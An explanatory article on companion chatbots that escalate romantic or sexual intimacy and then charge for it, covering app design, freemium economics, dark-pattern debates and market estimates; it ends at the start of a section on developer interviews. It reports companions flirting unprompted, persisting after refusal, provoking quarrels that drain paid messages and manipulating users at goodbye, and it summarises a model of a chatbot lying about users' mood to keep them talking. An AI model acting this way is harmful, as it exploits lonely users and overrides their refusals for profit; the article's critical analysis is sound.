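# Monetized intimacy escalation in companion chatbots and the incentives behind it

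## What companion chatbots are and how they earn money

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI with a lasting character, offered for friendship, romance or role-play. Some companion apps sell romantic or sexual closeness in roughly this sequence. A new user names a character and starts to chat. After some small talk, the character's messages turn flirtatious. A blurred picture then appears in the chat, and when the user taps it, a subscription screen opens.

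That sequence is a composite, but first-hand accounts of Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, come close to it. A writer for UnHerd (2023) reported that the character offered selfies "for a price" within five minutes of the first hello and continued its advances after a stern refusal. In ThePrint's *I tried the Replika AI companion* (2023), a researcher describes a slower version, in which the character seemed to be flirting after a few sessions. When the researcher asked about romantic feelings, it replied that this line of conversation required a $70 yearly subscription. Other Replika users have described the blurred pictures.

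In monetized intimacy escalation, a chatbot or its app increases romantic or sexual closeness, then charges for the next step. Escalation is the increase in closeness, for example through a declaration of love or a sexual remark. A teaser is a message, blurred image or locked feature that hints at intimate content before the user pays. The paywall is the point at which the user must pay to continue.

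Each of these also occurs without the others. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had dated an AI companion. One woman's companion turned every topic toward sex and kept doing so after she objected, but by her account nobody was selling her anything. Another woman's companion picked quarrels and blocked her. Her attempts to make peace used up the day's free messages, and she then had to pay for more. Nothing in that exchange was sexual, so it is relevant to how apps profit from keeping people talking rather than from selling erotic content.

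### Which products count

Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, searched the Apple and Google app stores in October 2025 for apps in which the character kept a recognizable identity, the user could write freely instead of picking from fixed replies, and a generative model produced the answers. They found 489 after excluding apps whose characters mainly did a job, such as designing tattoos or coaching users on dating.

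General assistants like ChatGPT and Claude fell outside the count because they have a name but no lasting social identity. Even so, five of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had romantic relationships with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, also had a companion mode for paying subscribers. According to Quartz's *AI sex sells. OpenAI wants a piece*, a deeper relationship with the character unlocked more features. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) notes that the mode later disappeared.

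Brigham and colleagues then went through 30 of the companion apps using a fixed script. Sixteen let users publish characters for others to talk to. Thirteen offered only private characters, often just one, and many of these used the words "girlfriend", "boyfriend" or "friend". One app worked too badly to classify. The difference affects who is responsible for a character's behavior. In an app with published characters, another user may have written a character's flirtatious personality, while the company supplies the model and sets the prices.

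### The parts of a companion app

A companion chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a passage piece by piece. When the user sends a message, the app typically combines it with a description of the character, the company's instructions, notes about the user and the recent conversation. The model continues this combined text, and the app displays the continuation as the character's reply. The character seems to persist from one message to the next because the app includes the same description each time.

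That description can be a name and a few traits from a menu, or long free text. It strongly shapes the chatbot's behaviour, and the user may not know what is in it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants began a romance with a character that another user had modelled on a figure from a book she had not read. The character seemed a gentleman at first but became possessive and insulting. The figure in the book turned out to have a mental illness.

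A companion's memory is a store of notes that the app's code feeds back to the model when they seem relevant. Some notes come from earlier chats. Scientific American explains that users can also type in an invented backstory, which then serves as the companion's "memories". Pictures and speech usually come from separate models. An image generator turns a written description into a picture, and the app's code determines whether to show the result, blur it or charge for it. A user who sees only a blurred image cannot tell whether the app has generated a finished picture.

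The remaining part is ordinary software, like that in any shop or game app. It counts messages, keeps balances, sends notifications and opens the subscription screen when some condition holds. It can also put ready-made lines into the chat. According to Replika's help pages, the product combines the company's own and third-party language models with "scripted dialogue content". In one harmless example from the company's blog, choosing an entry such as "I can't sleep" from a help menu starts a script that the company prepared with therapists. The outline of The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, an interview with the app's founder, refers to an earlier time of "90% scripts & retrieval models". A retrieval model picks its reply from a stock of existing ones.

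A sexual advance can reach the user in several ways. The model may produce it without being asked, because of its training or because the character description encourages it. A programmer or marketing team may have written it in advance and tied it to a trigger, such as the tenth message or the third day without a purchase. It may also appear outside the conversation. In EVA AI Girlfriend, Brigham and colleagues found advertisements for the premium subscription that read as if the companion had written them.

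These routes are hard to tell apart from the outside. In the app CHAI, a researcher from the same team typed only "Hi" to a character that had no sexual traits, and an age check came up before the reply, which the team took as a sign of sexually explicit content. Nothing on the screen shows whether a model or a script triggered the check. The cause is easier to guess in Dazed's *I had a love affair with a robot*, whose writer asked a free Replika whether it was gay and got the curt answer that such a conversation was not possible at their relationship level. A language model alone would probably have answered, so the refusal looks like it came from a rule in the app's code.

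Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Playing Games with My Heart*, a screen-by-screen study of five popular companion apps. They recorded 171 instances of an app presenting its character as human-like. They traced 84 to text or images from the model and 67 to the interface, and could not separate the two in the remaining 20. The source of an advance matters for judging the company. A scripted teaser that opens a subscription screen is evidence that the company chose to sell that way. A stray explicit message from a model is weaker evidence, since it could equally come from careless training or a character another user wrote.

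### What users pay for

Companion chatbots mostly use the freemium model, in which basic use is free and extras cost money. The steadiest income comes from subscriptions, which unlock a bundle of features for a monthly or yearly fee. Many apps also sell an in-app currency of coins, gems or tokens, which users spend on single items such as a picture or a dress. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined had one. The currency makes it harder for users to see how much real money they have spent, and it tends to leave them with a balance too small to use, which encourages another purchase. In Linky, one of the five apps, users can also spend it on random draws of cards of varying rarity, a form of gambling familiar from mobile games.

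Advertising brings in money from users who never pay. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat. Six of the 30 apps in Brigham and colleagues' sample gave users currency for watching advertisements, and three gave it for time spent in the app. This income depends on how often people open the app and how long they stay, whatever they talk about.

Intimacy levels connect the other revenue streams. An intimacy level is a score that rises with use or spending and unlocks closer behaviour or new features. Twelve of the 30 apps had levels of some kind, and in some of them a higher level let users request photos. Linky, Paradot and Replika keep a score for the user's relationship with a particular character, and Rauh and colleagues list increased "intimacy" among the things a higher score unlocks. Users can often reach the next level slowly by chatting or faster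 by paying.

What lies behind the paywall varies from app to app, but the same items keep coming back.

| What the user pays for | Examples |
|---|---|
| Explicit chat | Five of the 30 apps in the sample of Brigham and colleagues openly sold "spicy" or "NSFW" (sexually explicit) conversation |
| Pictures | Quartz describes apps that charge tokens for images; five of the 25 apps with image or video generation in the sample of Brigham and colleagues sold or allowed "spicy" ones |
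| A romantic setting | Replika kept statuses such as partner and spouse for paying users, according to Scientific American |
| Memory | Paradot told a tester that it was creating memories, then showed an upgrade offer when the tester tried to read them, as Rauh and colleagues found |
| More conversation | Nineteen of the 30 apps sold some form of better chat, such as unlimited messages, in the count of Brigham and colleagues |
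| Outfits | Seven of the same 30 apps let users dress the companion, mostly for money, and six of these offered revealing clothes such as underwear or bikinis |

When a companion app charges for a romantic setting, it is selling the relationship itself. Mozilla's *Replika* (2024), a privacy review, describes an upgrade to "Romantic Partner" that also unlocked new topics and voice calls. According to Dazed, the free version allowed only platonic friendship. This design gives users a reason to pay when they start to want more than friendship, and a character that flirts brings them to that point sooner.

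Rauh and colleagues found features in all five apps whose cost appeared only after the user tried to use them. Quartz describes free trials that end just as the conversation gets interesting.

### Open sale and unsolicited teasers

Critics often call these designs dark patterns. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared 19 definitions and found little agreement. Some definitions require a trick, while others require harm to the user or intent by the designer. Under one of their tests, based on user welfare, a dark pattern is an interface that changes users' options, or the information they have about those options, so that the designer gains at the users' expense. Rauh and colleagues adopted this definition for companion apps and added that the designer's intent makes no difference.

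An adult chatbot's front page might state that the app offers sexual role-play and give the monthly price. If an adult reads this, subscribes and gets what was promised, the company gains without misleading anyone, and the buyer could have compared prices or walked away. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants chose his apps in much this way. He was drawn to Kindroid because it could make explicit images, and to Nastia AI because its images could be even more explicit. Brigham and colleagues point out that sexual interaction with a companion can be a good experience for adults, and ask that apps label it clearly for those who do not want it.

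A user might sign up for company on an app advertised as a friend for lonely people. Some days later, the character confesses desire and sends a blurred picture, and a price appears. This case fits two of the properties that Mathur and colleagues use to sort dark patterns. The design is deceptive because it creates false beliefs, by omission as well as by false statements, about what kind of product this is and why the message came. It also hides information that the user needs, because it doesn't show the cost until an attachment has begun to form.

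Users of companion chatbots usually know that their admirer is a machine, so a charge of deception has to rest on false beliefs about what the product and its messages are for. Dating and messaging apps offer clearer examples of deception, in which the false belief is about a human being. Chen and Hiniker recount that Match Group came under a permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) after it used notices of "fake love" interest to sell subscriptions. A US government complaint that followed an FTC referral alleges that the makers of Sendit, a messaging app for teenagers, sent users provocative and sometimes romantic messages that seemed to come from their own contacts. The charge against companion chatbots is narrower, but still serious when the advertising promised friendship and the romantic advance is meant to make a sale.

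Real apps can fall between the two cases. Luka, the company behind Replika, has maintained that it never intended the app for erotic role-play (sexual scenes that user and chatbot write together). PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* reports that users pointed to advertisements promising sexual relationships. Someone who installed Replika because of such an advertisement got roughly what it offered, but anyone who came for emotional support and met the same flirtation did not get what they came for.

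Some critics object to the product even when it is sold openly and without deception. Mathur and colleagues observe that many recognized dark patterns, such as constant nagging, are entirely truthful. They also report that philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, and that some think an openly offered incentive can manipulate people if it is hard enough to resist. On that view, selling affection to someone who badly lacks it may be unfair even if the prices are stated honestly. Another objection is that a bargain that suits each customer may still harm other people.

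The advocacy group TJLP (2025) jointly filed a complaint to the FTC about Replika with the Young People's Alliance and Encode, alleging that human-like design in itself deceives users into unhealthy attachment to a commercial product. If that is right, no price list or content label would be enough, because the character itself would be deceptive.

This position is hard to limit, because novels and films also draw people into attachments to fictional characters. Mathur and colleagues concede that tests of welfare and autonomy have difficulty separating dark patterns from ordinary persuasive marketing. The researcher who was asked for $70 was not annoyed, and thought subscriptions were the best business model for artificial intimacy because paying customers are less likely to become the product. Deciding whether openly selling intimacy harms people requires evidence about dependence, spending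 and loneliness, while the case against an app that markets itself as a friend can start with its advertising and payment screen.

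## The economic argument that escalation pays, and its limits

Companies pay for the computing power behind every chatbot reply, but most people who install a freemium app never buy anything. RevenueCat, which sells software for managing app subscriptions, used 2025 data from more than 115,000 apps of all kinds for its *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026). In freemium apps, typically 2.1% of installs led to a paid subscription within 35 days. The figure for AI apps was slightly higher, at 2.4%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The rate for companion chatbots may be higher or lower.

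If about two users in a hundred pay, those two have to cover the cost of serving the other 98, unless advertising helps. A company can reduce that cost with a daily message limit. It can also try to turn more free users into subscribers, and romantic or sexual escalation might be one way to do that.

A flirtatious message with a blurred picture gives the user a desire they can satisfy immediately by paying, so arousal should mainly raise the conversion rate. Attachment takes longer, but after some weeks the companion has a history with the user that a rival app cannot easily copy, which should make the user slower to leave and less sensitive to price. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too heavily on companions, points out that the company controls access, memory and the model's behaviour, so its decisions gain economic force once a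 user is attached. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) argue that companion platforms sell "continuity", since users have to keep paying to keep the relationship as it was.

Companion apps also have a reason to escalate early. In RevenueCat's data, 55% of all cancellations of three-day trials happen on the first day, and the company's chief executive concludes that users decide in their first session whether to pay and whether to keep using an app. If companion apps follow the same pattern, a character that waits three weeks to flirt will miss most potential customers. That would fit the experience of UnHerd's writer, whose Replika began selling almost at once.

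### The arithmetic of a teaser

The subscription revenue from a group of new users is

**revenue = N × c × p × L**

where N is the number of sign-ups, c the conversion rate, p the monthly price and L the average number of months that a subscriber stays. To get from revenue to profit, the company subtracts the cost of free use and the cost of serving subscribers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people sign up, 2% of them subscribe at $12.50 a month, and subscribers stay for four months on average. That makes 200 subscribers and $10,000 in revenue. If teasers raise conversion to 3%, 300 people subscribe and revenue rises to $15,000. But if the teasers also make subscribers leave sooner, the gain shrinks, and it disappears when the average stay falls to about 2.7 months ($10,000 divided by 300 × $12.50).

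| Invented case | Sign-ups | Conversion rate | Average stay | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teasers | 10,000 | 2% | 4 months | $10,000 |
| Teasers, same stay | 10,000 | 3% | 4 months | $15,000 |
| Teasers, shorter stay | 10,000 | 3% | 3 months | $11,250 |
| Teasers, much shorter stay | 10,000 | 3% | 2 months | $7,500 |
| Teasers, fewer sign-ups because of a bad reputation | 6,000 | 3% | 4 months | $9,000 |

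When the same share of subscribers leaves every month, the average stay in months is one divided by that share. An average stay of four months means monthly churn of 25%, and 2.7 months means about 37.5%. So a teaser that raises conversion by half still pays if it raises churn by less than half.

The effect on revenue depends heavily on who leaves. Suppose the original 200 subscribers don't mind the teasers and still stay for four months, while the extra 100 feel cheated and cancel after one. The average paid stay drops to three months, but the company earns $1,250 more than before, because those 100 people would otherwise have paid nothing. Even if all 100 got full refunds, the average would only fall to the break-even point. Teasers reduce revenue from the same number of sign-ups only if they put off people who would have subscribed anyway, such as someone who came for friendship and would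 have paid for longer chats.

Costs can change the result too. If free use costs 30 cents per sign-up, the company spends $3,000 with or without teasers, so the $5,000 gain stays the same. But subscribers who want pictures and long erotic scenes may cost more to serve. If the cost of serving a subscriber rises from $2.50 to $5 a month, the company keeps $7.50 a month from each of 300 people instead of $10 from each of 200, and subscribers have to stay at least 3.6 months on average for the teasers to pay.

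RevenueCat's figures suggest that apps can lose subscribers quickly and still earn good first-year revenue. AI apps lose subscribers 30% faster than other apps but earn 41% more per paying user. PPC Land reports that the median paying user of an AI app brought in $30.16 in the first year, against $21.37 for other apps, although only 6.1% of monthly subscriptions to AI apps lasted twelve months. But the category also includes photo editors and writing tools, so the figures don't measure the effect of teasers.

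### What each revenue stream rewards

A company funded by advertising earns more when people spend more time in its app. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) formally models how this incentive affects a product. In the model, each company chooses how "addictive" to make its service. More addictiveness makes the service worse overall but makes each additional minute harder to resist. A user who foresees this is less willing to join, but spends longer in the app after joining.

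A company without competitors will therefore add addictiveness until the user has no more time to give or would refuse to join if it added more. In Ichihashi and Kim's illustrative example, a user with plenty of free time would spend 0.69 units of time on a service with no addictiveness and get a net benefit of 0.15. The level of addictiveness that is best for the company raises the time to 1 unit and leaves the user with no net benefit. Competition can make things worse when users have little time to spare, because each company then has to take time from the others.

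In the model, addictiveness falls to zero when companies charge a flat price, because extra minutes then bring in no revenue. Users do not always gain, because the price can exceed what the better quality is worth to them.

Chatbot companies that charge a flat price have a further reason to avoid heavy use, because each extra message costs them money. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes an assistant product (not a companion) that limits this cost with a monthly computing budget for each subscriber. On this logic, the ideal subscriber pays every month and rarely uses the product. But subscribers who rarely use a product may cancel. PPC Land reports that 26% to 40% of people who chose to cancel a subscription, depending on the type of app, did so because they weren't using it enough. A company with a flat subscription therefore benefits from enough use to secure the next renewal,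 while use beyond that adds to its costs.

In-app currency, unlike a subscription, lets the company charge separately for each picture or scene, so a user's spending has no fixed limit. A subscriber who pays $12.50 a month can pay more only by changing plan. To continue the invented example, $10,000 could come from 200 people who each buy ten $5 token packs, or from 20 people who each buy a hundred. In the second case, the company would depend on a few heavy spenders and would have good reason to keep offering them something new to buy. Ichihashi and Kim's result about flat prices does not cover in-app currency, and there seems to be no published formal model of how a companion app should set its prices.

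| Revenue stream | What raises income | An extra hour of chat | Where escalation fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | More time and more visits | Room for more advertisements, but more computing | It can hold the user's attention, and a paywall would interrupt it |
| Flat subscription | New subscribers and renewals | More computing and no extra payment | It can sell the first month, with an uncertain effect on renewal |
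| In-app currency | More purchases by each buyer | Pays only if it leads to a purchase | Each new step can carry its own price |

Putting a picture behind a paywall also conflicts with earning from advertising, because it narrows access. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), which models services such as Netflix that sell both subscriptions and advertising, finds that a platform has to widen access to its content to earn from attention.

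Companies that sell general assistants already combine subscriptions with advertising. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) report in *Monetizing Intelligence* that OpenAI's advertising in ChatGPT had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026. When the advertising launched, free users could avoid it by subscribing or by accepting fewer messages a day. In Ji and colleagues' model, advertising can pay for useful service to people who would get none from a platform that relied on subscriptions alone. A companion company with advertising income would have less need to turn free users into subscribers and more reason to keep them talking, but only up to a point. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models AI services that choose between the two sources of income, and in that model heavy advertising raises revenue now but weakens retention and later subscriptions.

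### Why engagement and revenue come apart

Writers on companion apps often treat engagement and revenue as nearly the same thing. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, state that advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases all benefit from extended engagement. Of the six apps they examined, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and all but the wellness app Flourish sold premium extras. Advertising revenue is directly linked to time spent in the app, but longer conversations raise subscription revenue only if they make people more likely to subscribe or renew.

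*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest of about three cents of subscription income per hour of use, which advertising might increase fivefold. At three cents an hour, an hour a day would bring in about 90 cents a month. But the figure is an average, which is easily confused with the income from an extra hour. It does not mean that a subscriber who stays an hour longer tonight will pay three cents more.

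Hard paywalls, which ask for money before the user can do much, are a clearer contrast. They turn away most people and so give up a great deal of free use. Yet RevenueCat (2026) reports that apps with hard paywalls earned $3.09 per install within 60 days, against $0.38 for freemium apps, and kept almost the same share of yearly subscribers after a year (27%, against 28%). This is only a correlation, since an app that people already want can more easily charge upfront. Still, it counts somewhat against the idea that a company must first draw users into a long free relationship. RevenueCat defends freemium on the grounds that free users can spread the word or make the app more valuable to others, and neither benefit requires a teaser.

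Engagement depends on both how long sessions last and how often users start them. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models a case in which very addictive content lengthens each session but repels users, so they start fewer sessions. A companion that becomes sexual without being asked could have the same effect, and minutes per session would not show that users had stopped coming back.

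*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) presents a formal model of deceptive companions, in which a support chatbot knows whether the user needs support and gains one point whenever the user keeps talking. For example, if 30 of 100 users need support, and users continue only when they think there is at least a 50% chance that they need it, an honest chatbot would keep 30 of them talking. The chatbot does better if it tells those 30, and 30 of the other 70, that they are in a bad state. A user who gets this message has exactly a 50% chance of needing support, which is just enough for them to continue, so 60 users keep talking instead of 30.

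Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception leaves users no worse off, but this holds only in comparison with a chatbot that gives no information. With the paper's payoffs, the average user in this example gets 0.35 from either of those chatbots and 0.50 from an honest one. In the model, the chatbot also has to lie less often when users have a good sense of their own mood.

This model has no prices, so it establishes only that a chatbot that gains from engagement has an incentive to lie. If the company sells flat subscriptions, the 30 extra conversations are a cost unless they help secure a renewal. The company could still end up with the deceptive chatbot if it measures success by conversations because they are easier to count than renewals months later.

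### The charge of exploitation

Muldoon and Parke argue that companion companies exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. They start from the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises a good life but stands in the way of it. They argue that a lonely person who turns to a companion app may have this kind of attachment. The person wants to be less lonely, but the company earns more as the person grows more dependent, so it can profit from prolonging the loneliness it offers to relieve. They call this the engagement-wellbeing paradox.

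They describe three ways it can work. Constant affirmation can lead users to rely on the app to manage their feelings. The company can change the character or add charges without the user's consent, and only the user can get hurt. Time with an undemanding companion may also replace time with people, so the user loses practice at human relationships and needs the companion more.

Muldoon and Parke describe "emotional upselling loops", in which a company deepens an attachment in order to sell the next extra. They mention users who received unrequested, locked audio messages with the text "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time". Rauh and colleagues observed a similar mixture of affection and selling in Replika, which places the companion's figure behind the subscription screen and has it respond warmly when the user buys something for it. Muldoon and Parke also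 object to advertisements in which Replika's maker, Luka, addressed lonely men and people with childhood trauma. If such people are more likely to pay for affection, these advertisements raise the conversion rate by attracting vulnerable users.

How well the economics supports Muldoon and Parke's argument depends on the revenue stream. A subscription company loses every later payment from a user who makes friends and cancels in month three, so it has a real incentive against the user's recovery. A dependent user who chats for five hours a day is less attractive to the company under a flat price, but much more attractive if the user buys tokens along the way. Muldoon and Parke concede that commercial and user interests partly align, since people will also pay for something that does them good, and that the harmful pattern does not affect everyone. The paradox holds only if people stay because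 they remain lonely, not because they enjoy the product. Their article argues that this is the case but does not measure spending or wellbeing, so the claim that attachment or arousal raises spending remains a plausible assumption.

Making money from the wish for intimacy is also nothing new. Chen and Hiniker place companion chatbots alongside dating apps, pornography, escort services and dating coaches. Companion chatbots are unusual because the object of the user's affection can also deliver the sales pitch, at any hour and with access to the whole history of the relationship.

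### Do choice and reputation protect users?

The most common reply is that adults want this content and are entitled to buy it. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended a plan to allow erotica for verified adults in ChatGPT by writing that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and comparing the change to R-rated films. Zilan Qian, an Oxford researcher interviewed for the same article, expected erotic content to bring OpenAI "quick money".

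It is hard to dispute that adults want erotic content, and an adult who looks for an erotic chatbot and finds one at a stated price has little to complain about. But this demand only justifies selling to people who ask, and teasers are aimed at people who haven't asked, or haven't yet. One of the 20 long-term users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed was using a companion on the app Nomi to work through emotions when the character developed a sexual fetish unprompted. The user tried everything that other users recommended, could not stop it, and deleted the companion after two or three weeks. Nomi's founder, Alex Cardinell, told O'Brien that the companions are not designed for sex and that whether a friendship turns romantic depends very much on the user, which was plainly not this user's experience.

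Openness about price helps most when it comes before attachment. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, when users have plenty of free time, a company without competitors limits how addictive it makes its service only because users can foresee the effect and refuse to join. An app that presents itself as a friend and reveals the romantic offer later weakens this protection, because users join without knowing about the offer and find it harder to leave once they do. In interviews by Eom and colleagues, people who were less attached to a platform described switching as a possible response to harm, especially if they could take their chat history with them. One man said that giving up his companion would be "very tough", although he would look for another platform.

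These interviewees rejected both prohibition and deregulation, and their views on measures such as age checks depended on how a company carried them out. They were volunteers from Reddit communities for companion users, so the sample probably included few people who had quit in disgust. Even so, their answers count against the idea that respecting users' choices means leaving the market unregulated.

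Reputation could restrain companies even where individual choice fails. In the invented example, a company that gains 50% more subscribers through teasers loses the entire gain if bad publicity cuts sign-ups by more than a third. De Freitas and colleagues found that emotionally manipulative goodbyes increased people's stated intention to leave an app and to speak badly of it. Another interviewee in Eom and colleagues' study did leave Nomi, because its developers became confrontational with people who used the company's chat server to report real problems.

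The same interviews show how a company can weaken this restraint. According to the user who deleted the Nomi companion, developers told people who complained that they must have prompted the behaviour themselves, removed negative posts and blocked the posters. A teaser also brings in money immediately, while a bad reputation builds over months, so some of the damage arrives too late to matter to a company with a short horizon. RevenueCat counts more than 14,700 new subscription apps a month, up from about 2,000 in early 2022, so a small developer might abandon a disliked app and release another. An established brand has more to lose, since apps launched before 2020 still earn 69% of all subscription revenue.

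### App stores and payment companies

Apple and Google control what most people can install on their phones, and both have rules that restrict sexual apps. Banks and card processors can cut off a seller's income. In principle, these companies could stop monetized intimacy escalation faster than courts could.

In practice, several of the apps that Brigham and colleagues found in the stores openly sold explicit conversation. The stores also take a commission on many in-app purchases, so strict enforcement would cost them money. Their rules may even encourage developers to market apps less honestly. A developer who cannot describe an app as erotic in its store listing has a reason to call it a friend there and bring up the erotic features inside the chat. This is a conjecture about motives, but it would help explain why some users meet sexual offers in apps they installed for company.

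Payment companies have had more influence, at least in a neighbouring business. O'Brien describes how Civitai, a site for AI-generated images, allowed adult content from the start because its founders saw a lot of interest in it. In 2025, under growing pressure, including from card processors and a new US law against nonconsensual intimate images, it blocked users from making deepfakes of real people. Engagement then dropped, a commercial loss the company accepted.

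Civitai had remained a hub for pornography until pressure led it to ban one kind of content, fake images of real people. Such limits cover what a picture shows and whom it depicts, so they would do little to restrict a companion chatbot that tells a lonely user it loves them and then charges for a fully clothed selfie.

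## Market figures, prices and what developers say

Companion apps earn far less than general assistants, and a few dozen of them take most of the money. Appfigures, which models sales in the Apple and Google app stores, estimates that by July 2025 people worldwide had downloaded companion apps 220 million times and spent $221 million in them (BusinessGhana, *AI companion apps on track*). It puts downloads in the first half of 2025 at 60 million, 88% more than a year earlier.

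Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream*, which uses the same data, reports revenue of $82 million for that half-year. It counts 337 apps that earn money, 128 of them new in 2025, and forecasts revenue of just over $120 million for the full year. That forecast looks low, because it implies that revenue would fall by more than half after June.

Revenue per download roughly doubled in a year, to $1.18. This average includes people who install an app and never pay, and it depends on the period chosen. It is $1.00 for all spending and downloads up to July 2025, and $1.37 for the first half of 2025. Someone who installed an app in 2023 and still subscribes adds to revenue in 2025 but not to downloads, so the figure can rise because existing users keep subscribing as well as because new users pay more readily.

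The top 10% of apps, about 34 of them, earn 89% of the revenue. If that share applies to the first half of 2025, those 34 averaged about $2.1 million each over the six months, and the other 303 averaged about $30,000 each. Developers still have to pay for computing and advertising out of that $30,000.

*State of AI Apps 2026* (Ma, 2026) gives newer figures from Sensor Tower, another company that estimates app sales. Companion apps earned an estimated $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023. Revenue has grown faster than the number of users, which Ma reads as a sign that people are increasingly willing to pay for AI companionship.

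All generative AI apps earned $1.9 billion in that quarter, and companion apps took about 8% of it. Their share has shrunk because revenue from all generative AI apps grew more than 32-fold over the same three years. ChatGPT's mobile app alone earned nearly $1.3 billion in one quarter.

Ma also says revenue in the companion market is spread over many young companies, with no settled leader. This is compatible with the concentration in Appfigures' data, since 34 apps can share most of a market without any one of them dominating it.

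Companion apps earn little revenue per user. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a report from a UK research organisation, reports more than 16 million daily and 68 million monthly users of English-language companion apps worldwide. Sensor Tower's $150 million a quarter is $50 million a month, or about 74 cents per monthly user. This figure is rough because the revenue covers apps in every language, while the user count covers only English-language apps.

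### Why the totals differ

The largest estimate is for the UK alone. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body, estimated that the country's AI companion sector generated about £1.3 billion (about $1.7 billion) in 2024 and would grow by 32% a year for four years. The 2024 figure is more than seven times Appfigures' estimate of all spending in companion apps worldwide up to mid-2025.

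| Estimate | What it covers | Amount | Yearly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appfigures, in Gadget Review | Companion apps worldwide, first half of 2025 | $82 million | $164 million |
| Sensor Tower, in Ma | Companion apps worldwide, first quarter of 2026 | $150 million | $600 million |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism | The UK companion sector, 2024 | £1.3 billion | about $1.7 billion |

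Much of the gap probably comes from what each estimate counts as a companion. Appfigures counts apps in which people talk to ready-made or user-made characters with their own personalities. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), the analysis of 110 platforms behind the UK traffic figures, uses a broader definition that includes Snapchat, a messaging app with a built-in chatbot, as a "mixed-use" companion. About 150 million of Snapchat's 850 million users talk to that chatbot, so the analysis scales down Snapchat's traffic and revenue to match.

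If the £1.3 billion estimate uses the same method, much of it may be advertising income from people who occasionally ask Snapchat's chatbot a question. The wording also does not make clear whether the figure is what UK users spent or what UK-based companies earned.

The UK revenue estimate of £1.3 billion a year also fits poorly with UK traffic of 46 to 91 million visits a month. Together they imply about £1.20 to £2.40 per visit, which is hard to believe when Ark Invest estimated subscription income at only about three cents per hour of use. Either much of the sector's revenue doesn't come from those visits, or the revenue estimate is too high.

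Even the number of apps depends on the definition. The 337 apps Appfigures counted all had revenue. Brigham and colleagues found 489 three months later, but they included any app that met their description of a companion.

Sensor Tower's revenue estimates cover purchases made through Apple's and Google's app stores and leave out advertising, according to *AI on Mobile Skyrockets*, a summary of the company's yearly report. They also leave out subscriptions bought on a chatbot company's own website. Some companion services exist only on the web, so the estimates miss all of their income.

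The two app-data companies also treat store commissions differently. Appfigures' revenue estimates are normally what developers keep after the stores take their fee, according to its *AI Apps Break Revenue Records (And It's Not Just ChatGPT)*. Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026* (2026) reports revenue before the fee, and for China it covers only Apple's store. At a 30% commission, Sensor Tower's $150 million would be $105 million after the fee. However, press reports call Appfigures' companion figures "consumer spending", which usually means the amount before fees, so this correction may not be needed.

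Sensor Tower and Appfigures both publish estimates from models, not audited accounts. Sensor Tower's quarterly figure for early 2026 is more than three times Appfigures' quarterly average for the first half of 2025. Some of that difference is real growth and some comes from the companies' different methods, but readers can't separate the two using the published data.

### The missing figure for sexual and romantic features

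None of these estimates shows how much revenue comes from sexual or romantic features, and no published figure seems to isolate it. A store's records show when someone buys a month of a premium plan, but that plan may unlock unlimited messages, voice calls and explicit pictures, and the records don't show which of these the buyer wanted. Records of in-app currency show even less, because they include the purchase of tokens but not what the user spent them on.

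The companies know more, because they can see in an app's logs which locked feature a user tapped just before paying. But a person who pays after tapping a blurred picture might have subscribed the next day anyway to get longer chats. To measure how much revenue teasers add, a company would have to switch them off for a randomly chosen group of users and compare revenue from that group with revenue from the rest. No company appears to have published such a test.

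The closest substitute is the share of visits going to platforms whose companions are designed for flirting and sexual role-play, a category that *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* calls "mating". These platforms receive 44% of UK visits and 30% of visits worldwide. Applied to the UK range, 44% is between 20 and 40 million visits a month.

Demand for openly romantic and sexual companions is therefore large, but these platforms' share of visits may differ from their share of revenue, because many visitors never pay and those who do may pay more or less than users of other platforms. The categories also describe whole platforms, so a romance on a general friendship platform counts as friendship, and small talk on an erotic site counts as mating.

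App store data probably understate the sexual part of the market, though it is unclear by how much. Apple and Google restrict explicit apps, which gives the most explicit services a reason to sell on the web, and store estimates don't include their sales there.

Ma observes that revenue is growing faster than the number of users. Successful escalation would produce that pattern, but so would higher prices, better voices and pictures, or subscribers who stay longer because they like the product.

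### Four developers on how they earn money

In June 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published interviews with four people who had built and launched companion or role-play platforms, mostly alone. All four were competing for users with the larger Character.AI, which had millions of users and had restricted access for teenagers in 2025 after several lawsuits. Many of the people it turned away looked for a less strict alternative.

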